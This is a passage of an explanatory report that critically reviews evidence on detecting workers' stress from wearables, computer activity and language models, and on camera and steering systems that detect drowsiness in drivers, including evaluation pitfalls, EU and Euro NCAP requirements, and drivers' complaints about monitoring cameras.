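A model can combine many weak signals, which explains some of the difference. But Booth and colleagues, who surveyed earlier studies of stress in daily life, suggest that how studies handled stress scores also contributed. Studies that kept people's original scores found weak links, while those that sorted the scores into a few categories reported high accuracy. The best results tended to come from studies with the fewest categories. The design of a test can therefore affect its results as much as the sensors do.

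### Stress that researchers create

Researchers who induce stress in a laboratory know when each person should be stressed, and they can compare that period with a calm one. At work, most days fall between stressed and calm, and often the only label is the worker's own report of how stressed they felt.

*Stress Tracker*, a controlled study from 2020, measured how people touched a trackpad. When they clicked under stress, the finger's contact area was larger and varied more. The researchers could detect up to 94% of acute stress events by counting either change as a sign of stress. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, which also become more common when either change is enough. The researchers noticed that the stress faded with time, so a worker's clicks may show no sign of an argument that happened half an hour earlier.

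Even stress that researchers create doesn't always affect how people use a computer. In *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?* (Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues, 2021), 994 people did four mouse tasks under either high or low stress. The two groups reported different stress levels, but neither conventional statistics nor machine learning found a clear relationship between stress and how people used the mouse.

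The first results from real offices were more encouraging. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress*, also from 2021, reported a seven-week study of office workers in which stress was associated with a different balance between speed and accuracy in mouse movements. The researchers warned that a difficult task could both raise stress and change how someone moves the mouse. The association was statistically significant, so chance was an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't mean that mouse data could identify which of a worker's afternoons were stressful.

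Martinez, Grover and colleagues (2022), in *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress*, pointed out that laboratory studies had firmly established a link between HRV and perceived stress. It was unclear whether the link would hold in ordinary life, where stress is not induced and sensors are not research-grade.

### Testing on familiar people and days

Researchers test a model by training it on some of their data and checking its predictions against the rest. Suppose Ines rates her stress as 2 out of 5 nearly every day, while her colleague Tom usually answers 4. A model that can tell them apart by their resting heart rates can predict 2 for her and 4 for him. Its predictions will correlate strongly with their answers, even though it cannot tell which of Ines's days are bad. This method won't work for a new employee, whose usual answer isn't in the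 training data.

The data that researchers hold back determine what the score shows.

| Data held back for the test | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| Random answers | How well the model fills gaps for people and days it already knows |
| A continuous period from each person | How well it might work for someone who has already supplied answers |
| All the data of some people | How well it might work for a new user |
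| A whole workplace or year | How well it might work for a new customer, or after working life changes |

Morshed and colleagues obtained their 78% by dividing 4,747 answers into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth. The same person's answers could be in both the training and test sets. Participants had described their sleep each morning, and these descriptions alone gave an F1 score of 72%, higher than any other single source of data.

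That high score may partly reflect how the researchers split the data. Participants rated their stress about six times a day, and each day's ratings were all paired with the same bedtime and waking time. Morshed and colleagues don't report keeping each day's ratings together in the split. If they didn't, the model could identify a day by its sleep figures and repeat another rating from that day in its training data. Their test of daily stress can't have had this problem, because each day had only one rating, and a model using sleep data still scored 68%. Sleep data therefore probably does contain some information about the stress of a person whose other data the model was trained on.

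Random splits are even riskier when sensors take readings many times a minute. *Stress Monitoring in Healthcare* (2025) reported an F1 score of 93.7% on data from 15 nurses, with 11.5 million data points, or more than 750,000 per nurse. Two readings taken moments apart on the same wrist can be almost identical. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model is tested on an example almost the same as one it was trained on.

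The nurses' study also found that the system's performance fell by 8% a month. If that decline compounded, a score of 93.7% would drop to about 57% after six months. The system also gave 6.2 false alerts per 12-hour shift, about one every two hours, even though it issued alerts only when its confidence was at least 95%. A buyer who saw only the headline score would expect the system to perform much better than this.

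### Making the question easier

Some studies leave out mid-range answers and test only whether a model can tell very stressed people or days from very calm ones. Booth and colleagues give the example of keeping only the top and bottom 20%. A workplace system also has to classify the middle cases, which are probably the hardest.

Leaving out the middle cases raises a model's accuracy score without improving the model. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with workers' answers, and both follow a bell curve. If researchers split both at the midpoint, the model will put about 56% of cases in the correct half. If they keep only the highest and lowest fifths of answers, the same predictions will be correct about 61% of the time. This gain is far too small to explain scores of 90%, so those scores must come from something else, such as induced stress, testing on people whose data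 the model was trained on, or a much better signal.

Cutting a scale into two classes discards information even if researchers keep every answer. On a five-point scale cut between 2 and 3, answers of 2 and 3 fall into different classes, while 3 and 5 fall into the same one. Because people use the scale differently, some researchers instead divide each person's answers into a lower and an upper half. A worker who only answers "not at all" or "slightly" stressed will then have days labelled "high stress", and an employer who reads the label literally will worry unnecessarily.

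Researchers also often balance the classes before training, because a model may otherwise learn to ignore the rare one. The nurses' study did this partly by creating artificial examples, and the researchers credit their method with a 37% improvement in recall for chronic stress. Balancing the training data is reasonable, but the test data should keep the natural proportions, because a score from balanced test data reflects a workplace where people are stressed half the time.

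A score also needs a simple baseline for comparison. In the data that Booth and colleagues analysed, fewer than 5% of stress reports were above 3 on a five-point scale. If "stressed" meant 4 or 5, a program that never flagged anyone would be more than 95% accurate.

The e-mail study of 57 employees that Rana and colleagues cite shows why recall needs a baseline too. Its classifier identified all the employees who were at high risk of burnout, and 73% of those it flagged were at high risk (its precision), which gives an F1 score of 0.84. But a program that flagged all 57 employees would also identify everyone at high risk, and its precision would equal the share of employees at high risk. The classifier's result would therefore be impressive if only 30% of the employees were at high risk, but no better than flagging everybody if 73% were.

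### A test on 606 information workers

Booth and colleagues tried to avoid these shortcuts. They used data from 606 salaried information workers in the Tesserae Project, which started in mid-2018. For the first 56 days, participants received a daily text message linking to a survey that asked how stressed they currently were, from 1 ("no stress at all") to 5 ("a great deal of stress"). The researchers analysed 28,226 reports from the 597 people who answered at least seven times, or about 47 reports per person.

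Booth and colleagues calculated 488 features: 236 from a Garmin watch, 131 from a phone app, 103 from Bluetooth beacons and 18 describing weather and daylight. They divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, so no model was tested on people whose data it had been trained on. They predicted the original scores and left the middling ones in the data.

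Booth and colleagues measured success mainly by rank correlation (Spearman's ρ), which compares two orderings. If a model ranks a person's days by stress exactly as the person did, ρ is 1. If it reverses the order, ρ is −1, and if the two orders are unrelated, ρ is about 0. They calculated ρ separately for each participant and then averaged the results, so a model could not raise its score by predicting that Tom is generally more stressed than Ines.

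The best of the main models was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its mean ρ was 0.19. When the researchers shuffled each person's stress scores among that person's days and retrained the model, the mean ρ fell to 0.05. The real model exceeded that figure for 82% of participants, so the sensor data contained some information about stress. The model ranked days by stress slightly better than chance, but its errors in estimating each day's stress were no smaller than those of the models trained on shuffled scores.

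Garmin's stress score had a mean ρ of 0.00, and daily HRV had 0.01. The correlation for Garmin's score varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The watch would therefore have seemed to track stress for some of them. With about 47 reports per participant, chance alone would produce much of this variation, so a few satisfied users don't show that the score works for them.

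The most important feature was whether the person had gone to work that day. Most people would guess that workdays are more stressful than days off, and this feature can't help an employer compare one workday with another. Booth and colleagues didn't compare the full model with one that used only this feature, so it isn't clear how much the watch and phone added. They did add something, since the 15 most important features made up only about 22% of the forest's total weight.

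Adding scores from an anxiety questionnaire that participants filled in at enrolment raised the mean ρ to 0.25. A person's score is the same every day, so it can't by itself show which days are worse. It must have helped the model use the other data differently for anxious and calm people.

Booth and colleagues described correlations of 0.19 to 0.25 as small to medium and consistent with decades of research on behaviour and feelings. They concluded in 2022 that inferring daily stress from passive sensing was still a largely unsolved problem.

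### The same reports cut in two

To compare their results with other studies, Booth and colleagues also used an approach they had criticised. They split each person's reports at that person's median and trained models to predict whether a report was in the high or low class. The best model had an F1 score of 0.75, close to the 0.77 of an earlier study. Its accuracy was 0.62, precision 0.65 and recall 0.89.

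A program that ignored the sensors might have scored higher than the F1 of 0.75, although that figure looks much better than a correlation of 0.19. The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, assumes that all four figures come from a single table of results and that precision and recall describe the "high" class.

From the model's scores, we can calculate p, the share of reports in the high class, as about 64.5%. The model correctly flagged 0.89p of all reports and missed 0.11p. Since 65% of its alarms were correct, false alarms made up another 0.89p × 0.35/0.65, or about 0.479p. Its errors therefore total 0.589p. An accuracy of 0.62 means that 0.38 of all reports were misclassified, so p is 0.38/0.589, or about 0.645.

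| Per 1,000 reports | Model | Always answering "high" |
|---|---|---|
| High, labelled high | 574 | 645 |
| High, labelled low | 71 | 0 |
| Low, labelled high | 309 | 355 |
| Low, labelled low | 46 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.645 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Under these assumptions, always answering "high" beats the model on both measures. The model recognised only 46 of 355 low reports, or about 13%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share of high reports could be anywhere from about 62% to 67%, but even at 62%, always answering "high" would give an F1 score of about 0.77. If the figures are averages over separate tests, the calculation is only approximate. If they describe the "low" class, the same result holds with the labels swapped.

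Splitting reports at the median can produce such unequal classes because people can give only five answers. Someone who answers 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 has a median of 2. If reports at the median count as high, six of the seven are high.

The F1 score of 0.75 also isn't comparable with the 78% that Morshed and colleagues reported. In their study, a program that always gave the most common answer scored 37%, which suggests that they averaged the F1 scores of both classes. Calculated that way, the score of the model in the table would be about 0.47. Two studies can report almost the same F1 score for models of very different quality, so a buyer should ask which class the score describes and what a program would score by always giving the same answer.

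### From the simulated office to the real one

A team at ETH Zurich tested similar methods first in a laboratory and then at work. In the laboratory study, *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* (2023), 90 people worked in a simulated office. Models that used mouse and keyboard data sorted perceived stress into three levels with an F1 score of 0.625. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three levels were equally common. Mouse and keyboard data seemed to work better than heart rate variability (HRV).

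This was promising because employers could collect such data without buying wearables. *Stress detection in the office by how people click and type*, from stressnetwork.ch, reported the result in somewhat enthusiastic terms and mentioned that a study of Swiss employees was already under way.

*One does not fit all* (Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes a field study of 36 office employees. For eight weeks, the researchers recorded the employees' mouse, keyboard and heart data, and the employees reported their stress during working hours. The researchers first trained one-fits-all models on 35 people and tested them on the remaining one. The correlation between predicted and reported stress was only 0.078. It rose to 0.096 when the models could also use how the features changed over time.

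Personalised models did better, reaching an average ρ of 0.188 with mouse and keyboard data. The researchers tested them on continuous blocks of each person's data held back from training, which makes it harder for a model to score well by repeating the answer from an hour earlier.

*One does not fit all* raised the average correlation to 0.296 by choosing among several kinds of model and sets of features. This is the paper's most favourable figure, and when there are many options, one can score best by chance. Suppose a researcher tests ten useless models on the same 40 answers from one person. Their correlations will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the models are independent, the highest of the ten correlations will be about 0.25 on average. Luck has less effect with real models, because those trained on the same data resemble one another, but a researcher would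 need fresh data to tell how much of the gain is real.

The table below converts each correlation into the chance that a model would correctly pick which of two reports by the same person showed more stress. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The percentages are rough conversions that assume bell-shaped data, and don't come from the papers.

| Study | Prediction | Mean ρ | More stressful report picked correctly |
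|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | Garmin's stress score | 0.00 | 50% |
| Booth and colleagues | Daily HRV | 0.01 | 50% |
| Naegelin and colleagues | One-fits-all | 0.078 | 53% |
| Naegelin and colleagues | Personalised, mouse and keyboard | 0.188 | 56% |
| Booth and colleagues | Best main model, tested on new people | 0.19 | 56% |
| Booth and colleagues | Same model with anxiety questionnaire | 0.25 | 58% |
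| Naegelin and colleagues | Personalised, after optimisation | 0.296 | 60% |

Booth's one-fits-all model did better than the Zurich model, perhaps because it was trained on data from far more people. It could also use the difference between workdays and days off, while the Swiss employees reported their stress only during working hours. Random error in people's answers lowers all these correlations somewhat, but it can't explain why one model does better than another on the same answers.

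### How much a person's own data helps

The study by Morshed and colleagues gives more support to personalised models. When they tested a model on people whose data it had not been trained on, its F1 score for momentary stress was 46%, slightly below the 48% of random guessing. They then gradually added training data from the person being assessed, and with 15 days of it the model scored 68% on that person's later days. This figure is more relevant to employers than the 78%, because a real system would also have to use earlier days to predict stress on later ones.

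Several features of the study may explain why its result was better than the one in Zurich. Webcams recorded facial movements, and models using only these scored 68% when the same people were in both the training and test sets. Participants rated the previous 30 minutes at their desks, so the ratings and recordings covered the same short period. The best-performing models also used participants' reports of their sleep, meals and caffeine, so they didn't rely on passive sensing alone.

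Morshed and colleagues also split each person's ratings into high and low as evenly as possible, and excluded three people who gave similar answers most of the time. A real workplace includes people whose stress hardly changes, and a system built on the assumption that half their ratings are high will give them many pointless warnings.

Calendar data scored 48% for momentary stress, the same as random guessing, and e-mail and application use scored only about ten points higher. Facial movements were the most useful passive source, but participants were less comfortable sharing webcam data than any other kind.

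Personalised models require each worker to supply ratings first. At the rate in this study, a worker would give almost 90 ratings in 15 days. After a promotion or a move to another team, the worker might have to start again, because the old data would describe a different job.

Personalised models also need a stricter baseline. Booth and colleagues recommend comparing them with a program that always predicts the person's own average. Someone who has answered 90 questions has already revealed how stressed they usually are, so the sensors are useful only if they improve on that average.

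### New places, years and groups

A model that works for new people in one organisation may still fail in another. The best-known test of such transfer uses data from students. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) followed undergraduates at one American university for ten weeks in each of four years, from 2018 to 2021. Phones and Fitbits recorded their movements, phone use, calls and sleep. The dataset includes 497 people, some of whom took part more than once.

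Xu and colleagues tested 18 algorithms on a simple task, predicting whether a student reported at least mild symptoms of depression. They trained on data from some years, tested on data from others, and found that the algorithms could "barely generalize across datasets". The best one, their own, improved on the baseline by 15.9% in balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of each class that an algorithm identifies correctly, so an algorithm can't score well by always giving the same answer. The researchers considered their algorithm still far from ready for practical use.

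One reason is that the students' behaviour changed. Their daily steps fell by nearly half after the first COVID lockdown, and a model trained in 2019 could have flagged almost all of them as showing signs of depression. A similar problem could affect the model that Booth and colleagues trained on pre-pandemic data. Its most important feature was whether someone had gone to work, which may be a poor indicator of a workday for people who now work from home.

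All the students in GLOBEM attended the same university, so the differences between years were probably smaller than those between a bank and a hospital. The study also looked at students' depression over weeks rather than workers' stress on a particular day. It still shows that a vendor's success with one customer is weak evidence that its system will work for the next, especially if the two customers' staff work differently.

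Errors can also differ between groups within one workplace. Booth and colleagues checked whether age, gender, education, income, language proficiency or supervisory role predicted their model's accuracy, and generally found no significant effect. These factors also didn't predict the average stress that the model assigned to people. This second check matters because ρ calculated within each person can't reveal a constant bias. A model that scored every woman one point too high would still rank each woman's days in the same order.

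This is reassuring about that model, but its accuracy was low for everybody. *Relationship Between Chronic Stress and Heart Rate Over Time Modulated by Gender* suggests that the signals themselves can differ. It recorded office workers at 11 technology companies for five days with a chest patch and a wristband, and found that the link between chronic stress and heart rate depended on gender. A single rule for everyone could then overestimate stress in one group and underestimate it in another, and the errors might cancel out in the overall average.

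Tests also tend to leave out people who stop taking part. In the Tesserae data, participants who complied with the study on more days reported slightly lower stress, so the workers with the least data may be the ones an employer most needs to know about.

### Field results from 2026

*TrustmeWatcher* reports one of the newest results from ordinary workplaces. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 17 knowledge workers repeatedly rated their mood, tiredness, stress, productivity and other states. The researchers trained models on computer activity to predict seven scores on a scale of 0 to 6. They put each person's days in date order, trained on roughly the first 80%, used the next 10% to choose models and tested on the last 10%, leaving out a full day between periods.

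They measured errors by squaring them and taking the average, so lower numbers are better.

| Prediction | Average squared error in the test |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.8 |
| The average of everyone's answers | 1.3 |
| The person's own average | 0.85 |
| The model | 0.78 |

The model's error was 87% lower than that of random scores, but only 8% lower than that of predicting the person's own average every time. The 8% reduction means a typical error of about 0.88 points on the scale instead of 0.92, a difference hardly any worker would notice. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 87% figure, but the 8% figure shows how much monitoring the computer added.

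The improvement may also be uncertain. Half the participants had records for 18 days or fewer, so the test covered only about two days for a typical participant. But the study used the right comparison, and its result fits the earlier ones. Activity data seem to add a little to what is already known about a person.

Researchers have also started to give sensor data to large language models, which can draw on general knowledge about sleep, exercise and stress. In *BALMS*, Wu, Pillai and colleagues (2026) tested five such models without training them for the task. The models either read the data as text, retrieved similar past days, or wrote code to analyse the record. The researchers compared them with a program that ignored the sensor data and always predicted the average answer.

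The test of daily stress predictions used five months of Fitbit data from 16 people who rated their stress from 1 to 5. Always predicting the average rating gave a mean error of 0.48 points. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, had a mean error of 0.45 points when it wrote code and reasoned step by step. Only three of the 40 combinations of model and method beat the average for stress, and none did for anxiety among the GLOBEM students.

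The models did better at predicting the mood of 782 students in eight countries, where the best combinations reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.41. But this improvement might not come from the sensor data. The language models had to answer in whole numbers, and they could have reduced the error just by choosing a common answer. For example, if four people answer 3 and one answers 5, predicting the average of 3.4 for everyone gives an average error of 0.64, while always predicting 3 gives an error of only 0.40. Comparing the models' error with the error from always predicting the most common answer would test this explanation.

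Wu and colleagues tested four small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. Larger models generally did better when they read the data directly, so stronger ones might improve on these results. Wu and colleagues also didn't train any of the models on people's answers, and doing so could make a big difference.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, trained a language model and obtained better results on new groups. Their system first describes two weeks of phone and Fitbit data in words, noting, for example, a change in a student's routine. It then predicts anxiety or depression from the description alone. During training, it received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the student's answer. The researchers hoped that descriptions would transfer between groups better than raw numbers, since "sleeping less than usual" means much the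 same in any year.

The researchers trained the system on two years of GLOBEM data and tested it on a third, repeating this so that each of the three years was the test year once. On an anxiety scale of 0 to 6, its average error was 1.24 points, compared with 1.28 for the best earlier method and 1.37 for GPT-5.0, a far larger OpenAI model used without further training. Before training on the task, the small model's average error was 2.22 points.

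The gain over the earlier method was statistically significant but amounted to 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. On a second set of student data, where the groups were more alike, the error for anxiety was 1.08 compared with 1.09. The main comparison also doesn't include a program that always gives the average or most common answer, so it shows that the method is better than the other methods but not how much the sensor data improved any method's predictions.

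Language models can also explain their predictions, which could make a score more persuasive to a manager. Wu and colleagues used another language model to grade the explanations. Many of the open models wrote fluently but rarely compared periods or identified when something had changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the best explanations of the GLOBEM students' anxiety, citing evidence from the data, but its predictions were slightly less accurate than predicting the average answer every time, with an error of 0.81 compared with 0.80.

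## Fatigue detection in drivers and other safety-critical workers

Sensors have a better chance of detecting sleepiness than stress, because the eyelids close as a person falls asleep. Researchers can also check a sleepiness detector against a reaction test instead of relying only on workers' own reports. A missed case can be fatal. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341*, which sets rules for drowsiness warnings in new vehicles, driver fatigue plays a part in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU.

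### Reactions and eyelids

The psychomotor vigilance test measures how well a person can keep paying attention. In the standard version, the person watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a signal appears, which happens at irregular intervals of a few seconds. Researchers count lapses, usually defined as reactions that take longer than half a second or never come, and sleepy people have more of them. A sleepy person can't easily fake ten minutes of fast reactions, though someone who wants to be sent home could do badly on purpose.

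Drivers cannot take this test while driving. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) reviews the best-known passive alternative, PERCLOS, which is the percentage of time that the eyes are at least 80% closed, often calculated over one minute. Camera systems measure it as the share of frames that show closed eyes.

Suppose a camera takes 10 frames a second, or 600 a minute. In one minute, a driver's eyelids droop shut three times, for 1.3, 1.5 and 2 seconds, which gives 13 + 15 + 20 = 48 closed frames. Her PERCLOS is 48/600, or 8%. She also blinks 15 times, for a fifth of a second each, which adds 30 closed frames. A program that included the blinks in PERCLOS would report 78/600, or 13%.

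Abe found that some studies leave out fast blinks while others include them, and that some count an eye as closed when it is less than 25% or 30% open instead of 20%. Different devices can give different values when recording the same person at the same time, so a cut-off that works on one device may be wrong for another.

The main validation of PERCLOS dates from 1998, when Dinges and colleagues kept ten healthy adults awake for 42 hours and repeatedly gave them the vigilance test. According to Abe, PERCLOS identified lapses more accurately than the other measures the study tested, including blinks and brain waves. PERCLOS also detects reduced vigilance when the signals are sounds, so it must reflect more than people missing signals on a screen because their eyes are closed.

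### Steering, brain and wrist signals

Many vehicles infer drowsiness from steering instead. An alert driver makes frequent tiny corrections, while a drowsy one makes fewer of these and more large, sudden ones, and the vehicle wanders more within its lane. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) reviewed such systems for Britain's vehicle standards agency in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*. They describe steering-based systems as generally less accurate than cameras and usable only at higher speeds. Side winds and bumpy roads also affect steering, and Mercedes-Benz's system accounts for both, along with dozens of other factors.

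Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) describes it as more accurate than other methods but infeasible in real vehicles for now, because it is intrusive and sensitive to movement. The paper also points out that some researchers induce drowsiness with long, boring drives and others with sleep deprivation. A model trained on one kind of drowsiness may not recognise the other.

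Wristbands would be more comfortable, but according to Deans and colleagues, it is not known how accurate sensors are when they are practical enough for daily use. The Garmin energy score tracked students' tiredness only weakly, so there is little reason to assume that such sensors are highly accurate.

### From the laboratory to the road

Laboratory studies of camera systems report accuracies from about 72% to 99.6%, according to a review that Deans and colleagues cite. Many of these studies used acted behaviour, such as people pretending to yawn. The figures also describe different tasks. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.1% accuracy for recognising the state of the eyes, which does not show how accurately a program can tell why they are closed.

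*Lightweight and Real-Time Driver Fatigue Detection Based on MG-YOLOv8* reports 94.5% accuracy on videos of volunteers in a simulated driving environment. The researchers had first removed 22 of the 320 videos because the drivers wore sunglasses. If the program had failed on all 22, its accuracy would have been about 88%. In *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection*, Salas Yupanqui, Llanque Tipo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found none that had evaluated its model on the kind of computer a vehicle would carry.

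There are fewer studies in moving vehicles, and their results are mixed. The table shows some that Abe reviewed, all of which used PERCLOS or a close variant.

| Drivers | Comparison | Eye closure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 nurses on their commute | After and before a night shift | Higher after the shift |
| 16 night-shift workers on a closed track | After a night shift and after a night's sleep | No change |
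| 16 people aged 21 to 33 on a closed track | After 29 hours awake and after 8 hours' sleep | Higher after 29 hours awake |
| 17 people aged 50 to 65 on a closed track | After 29 hours awake and after 8 hours' sleep | No change |
| 89 people in automated driving on a motorway | Night and day | Higher at night |

The finding of no change in older drivers is worrying because many professional drivers are over 50. But small studies can easily miss a real difference, so it doesn't prove that PERCLOS fails in this group. The positive results compare averages, so they don't show that an alarm would work for an individual nurse.

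Results from aviation are similarly mixed. Abe describes a study of air traffic controllers at work in which PERCLOS was higher in the evening and at night in one unit but not in another. In another study, ten people did simulated aviation tasks while staying awake for up to 28 hours, and their PERCLOS didn't change. The device also recorded no change during the vigilance test, where PERCLOS usually detects fatigue, so the device may have been at fault.

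*Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* reports a far stronger result, a rank correlation of 0.94 between PERCLOS and controllers' own fatigue ratings. But the researchers had removed every rating at the midpoint of the seven-point scale. As in studies of stress, leaving out the middle ratings makes a measure look better than it would over a whole shift. They then sorted samples into two groups, 2,655 alert and only 157 fatigued.

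The most useful recent on-road study is the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026). It used data from 61 normally rested people who became drowsy on undemanding drives. During the trip, they rated their own sleepiness and a researcher rated it too. Observers scored it again afterwards.

The drivers tended to rate themselves as sleepier than the researcher and the observers did. Depending on how drowsiness was defined, the drivers' own ratings identified 64% to 74% of drowsy cases but also wrongly flagged 22% to 32% of alert ones. PERCLOS and the observers' ratings identified more of the drowsy cases, and combining measures improved accuracy further. Eye closures longer than two seconds occurred mostly when people were very sleepy, so they are fairly trustworthy evidence of severe sleepiness.

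Long eye closures are also a late sign of fatigue. Deans and colleagues describe a camera, Rear View Safety's RVS-350, that sounds an alarm after two seconds of closed eyes, or after four to seven seconds if the driver has just been talking or moving a lot. The longer delay presumably prevents false alarms. A truck at 90 km/h travels 50 metres in two seconds, but a driver who nods off during a phone call could travel 100 to 175 metres before the alarm sounds.

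Deans and colleagues found no independent performance data on the fatigue detection systems that fleets add to their vehicles, and no published data on whether they reduce crashes or injuries. Seeing Machines, whose Guardian system sends video to human reviewers, claims a 93% reduction in fatigue-related events but doesn't specify how it measured this. If the camera counts the events, the number could also fall because drivers have learned what triggers it.

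*AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025), from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), tested a Nauto camera on six risky behaviours performed in a heavy truck. The sponsor chose the tasks. Such a test can show whether a camera responds to acted behaviour, which is easier to detect than real sleepiness at 04:00.

### What the EU requires

EU law requires drowsiness warnings in all new cars, vans, trucks and buses that can go faster than 70 km/h. The rules use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 (fighting sleep). A system must warn the driver at level 8 (sleepy and making some effort to stay awake) and may warn at level 7.

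Manufacturers test their own systems on at least ten people, who rate their sleepiness about every five minutes once they begin to feel sleepy. The main requirement is for sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of drowsy cases in which the system gives a warning. The average across participants must be above 40% in a simulator, or at least 35% on an open road. If ten people each became sleepy once on the road, a system that warned four of them would pass. Manufacturers can instead show that the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road.

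The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors but sets no maximum number of false alarms, even though a system that warned every driver constantly would have a sensitivity of 100%. The European Commission deliberately set the standard low, on the grounds that the technology was relatively immature and measured drowsiness indirectly. Suppliers told Deans and colleagues that cameras have improved greatly since then, so the legal minimum may be a poor guide to how well the best current systems perform.

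From 2026, Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, recommends that systems detect at least 40% of drowsiness cases with no more than one false drowsiness alert per two hours of driving. A trucker who drove for nine hours a day could get four false alerts a day from a system that met this standard. For microsleeps, which are very brief episodes of sleep, the limit is one false alert per 100 hours. Deans and colleagues think Euro NCAP may accept so many missed cases because drivers switch off systems that annoy them.

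The EU test also depends on drivers' own sleepiness ratings, which the American road study found unreliable. If drivers overrate their sleepiness, some of the cases counted as missed may be people who were fairly alert, and the systems may perform better than their scores indicate. But people can also fail to notice that they are drowsy. In the simulator study *Mind the road*, PERCLOS was higher when the car partly drove itself than during manual driving, although participants' sleepiness ratings didn't differ significantly.

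### Sunglasses, eye shape and yawns

A camera measures how open the eyes look, which depends on more than drowsiness. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) reports a webcam test with ten users. In good light, the system gave false alarms in 6% of cases, mostly when people looked down or put a hand to their face. Drivers have to look down to check the speedometer. If the driver in the earlier example did so for six seconds in total and the system counted her lowered lids as closed eyes, her PERCLOS would rise from 8% to 18%.

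Low sun makes people squint, which narrows the eyes in much the same way. Sunglasses can hide the eyes completely, especially if they block the infrared light that many cameras use. Some systems then estimate attention from head position, which could miss a driver who falls asleep sitting upright.

Eye shape causes a more lasting error. Many programs divide the height of the eye opening by its width. If a program treats any ratio below 0.22 as closed, it would work for a driver whose ratio is 0.32 when wide awake, but one whose ratio is 0.21 would appear to be asleep all day. Ersoy and colleagues instead set the cut-off for each driver before the trip, which raised accuracy by 2% to 3%. This small average gain may be large for the few people whom the fixed cut-off misjudged. But if a driver is already exhausted when the cut-off is set, the program may treat drooping eyelids as normal.

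The RVS-350's specifications exclude people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows, which probably rules out a fair number of older drivers. Euro NCAP assesses how well systems cope with different skin complexions, eyelid openings, facial hair and eyewear. The EU regulation has no explicit requirement of this kind.

A yawn is weaker evidence of fatigue than a long eye closure, because people also yawn when they are bored. Camera systems can also mistake other mouth movements for yawns. The program tested on the videos without sunglasses sometimes classified talking as mild fatigue.

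### Drivers' complaints and makers' replies

The best-documented complaints come from people who deliver for Amazon, whose vans carry Netradyne cameras. A driver in Kentucky told CNBC that anyone who yawned would be told to pull over for 15 minutes, Citi Newsroom reported. According to Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, the driver also said that people who didn't comply might get a call from their boss. Amazon told the BBC that it was investing in safety and giving its delivery partners information to help keep drivers safe.

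Most of the other complaints concern distraction. In Fortune (2023), a driver said a colleague had received a violation for scratching his beard, which the camera classed as using a phone. The violation was disputed. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*, a Los Angeles driver complained that the camera gave a loud warning whenever another car cut in front of him. The cars really were too close, but he hadn't caused it.

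Drivers also told Motherboard that Amazon often dismissed their appeals against wrongly flagged events, according to Business Insider. Some covered the cameras with stickers, and others wore sunglasses so that their eye movements wouldn't count as distraction. False alarms can make a camera worse at detecting real sleepiness, because drivers who hide their eyes to avoid distraction alerts also hide them from drowsiness detection.

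An Amazon spokesperson said that accidents had fallen by 48% and distracted driving by 75% since the company introduced the cameras, Carscoops reported. Even if the cameras caused the whole fall in accidents, that wouldn't show that they detect drowsiness, because they also monitor seat belts, stop signs and following distance. Netradyne has since introduced a new sensor that it says can identify microsleeps and the percentage of eye closure over time, which are more direct signs of drowsiness than a yawn (Work Truck, *Netradyne’s New DMS Sensor Detects Early Signs of Drowsy Driving*, 2024).

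The drivers' accounts don't show how often false alerts occur, but some people in the industry acknowledge the problem. In *How should automakers address consumer acceptance of driver monitoring systems*, Optalert, which sells a competing system, describes false alerts in new vehicles as an increasing annoyance and blames companies that rushed products to market to meet the EU rules.

### A drowsy moment and an unfit shift

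A long eye closure is good evidence that a driver is drowsy now, but an employer may want to know whether a worker will be fit for the next ten hours. The evidence for PERCLOS mostly comes from comparing eye closure with lapses at about the same time, so a normal reading at the start of a shift is little help in predicting how alert the worker will be at the end.

In one sleep-deprivation study that Abe reviewed, 16 adults stayed awake for 38 hours, and their PERCLOS rose only after about 18 hours awake and peaked at 22. A nurse who gets up at 08:00 and starts a night shift at 20:00 has been awake for 12 hours, so a camera at the hospital entrance would probably classify her as alert. By 02:00 she would have been awake for 18 hours, with much of her shift still to go. A vigilance test at 20:00 could also miss fatigue that develops later in the shift.

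Losing a few hours of sleep is also hard to detect. In a simulator study of 41 adults, PERCLOS didn't change when people lost two or four hours of sleep, although a smaller study found it was higher after four hours' sleep than after eight. A driver with a newborn could therefore pass an eye check before work and still struggle to stay alert on a quiet motorway that afternoon.

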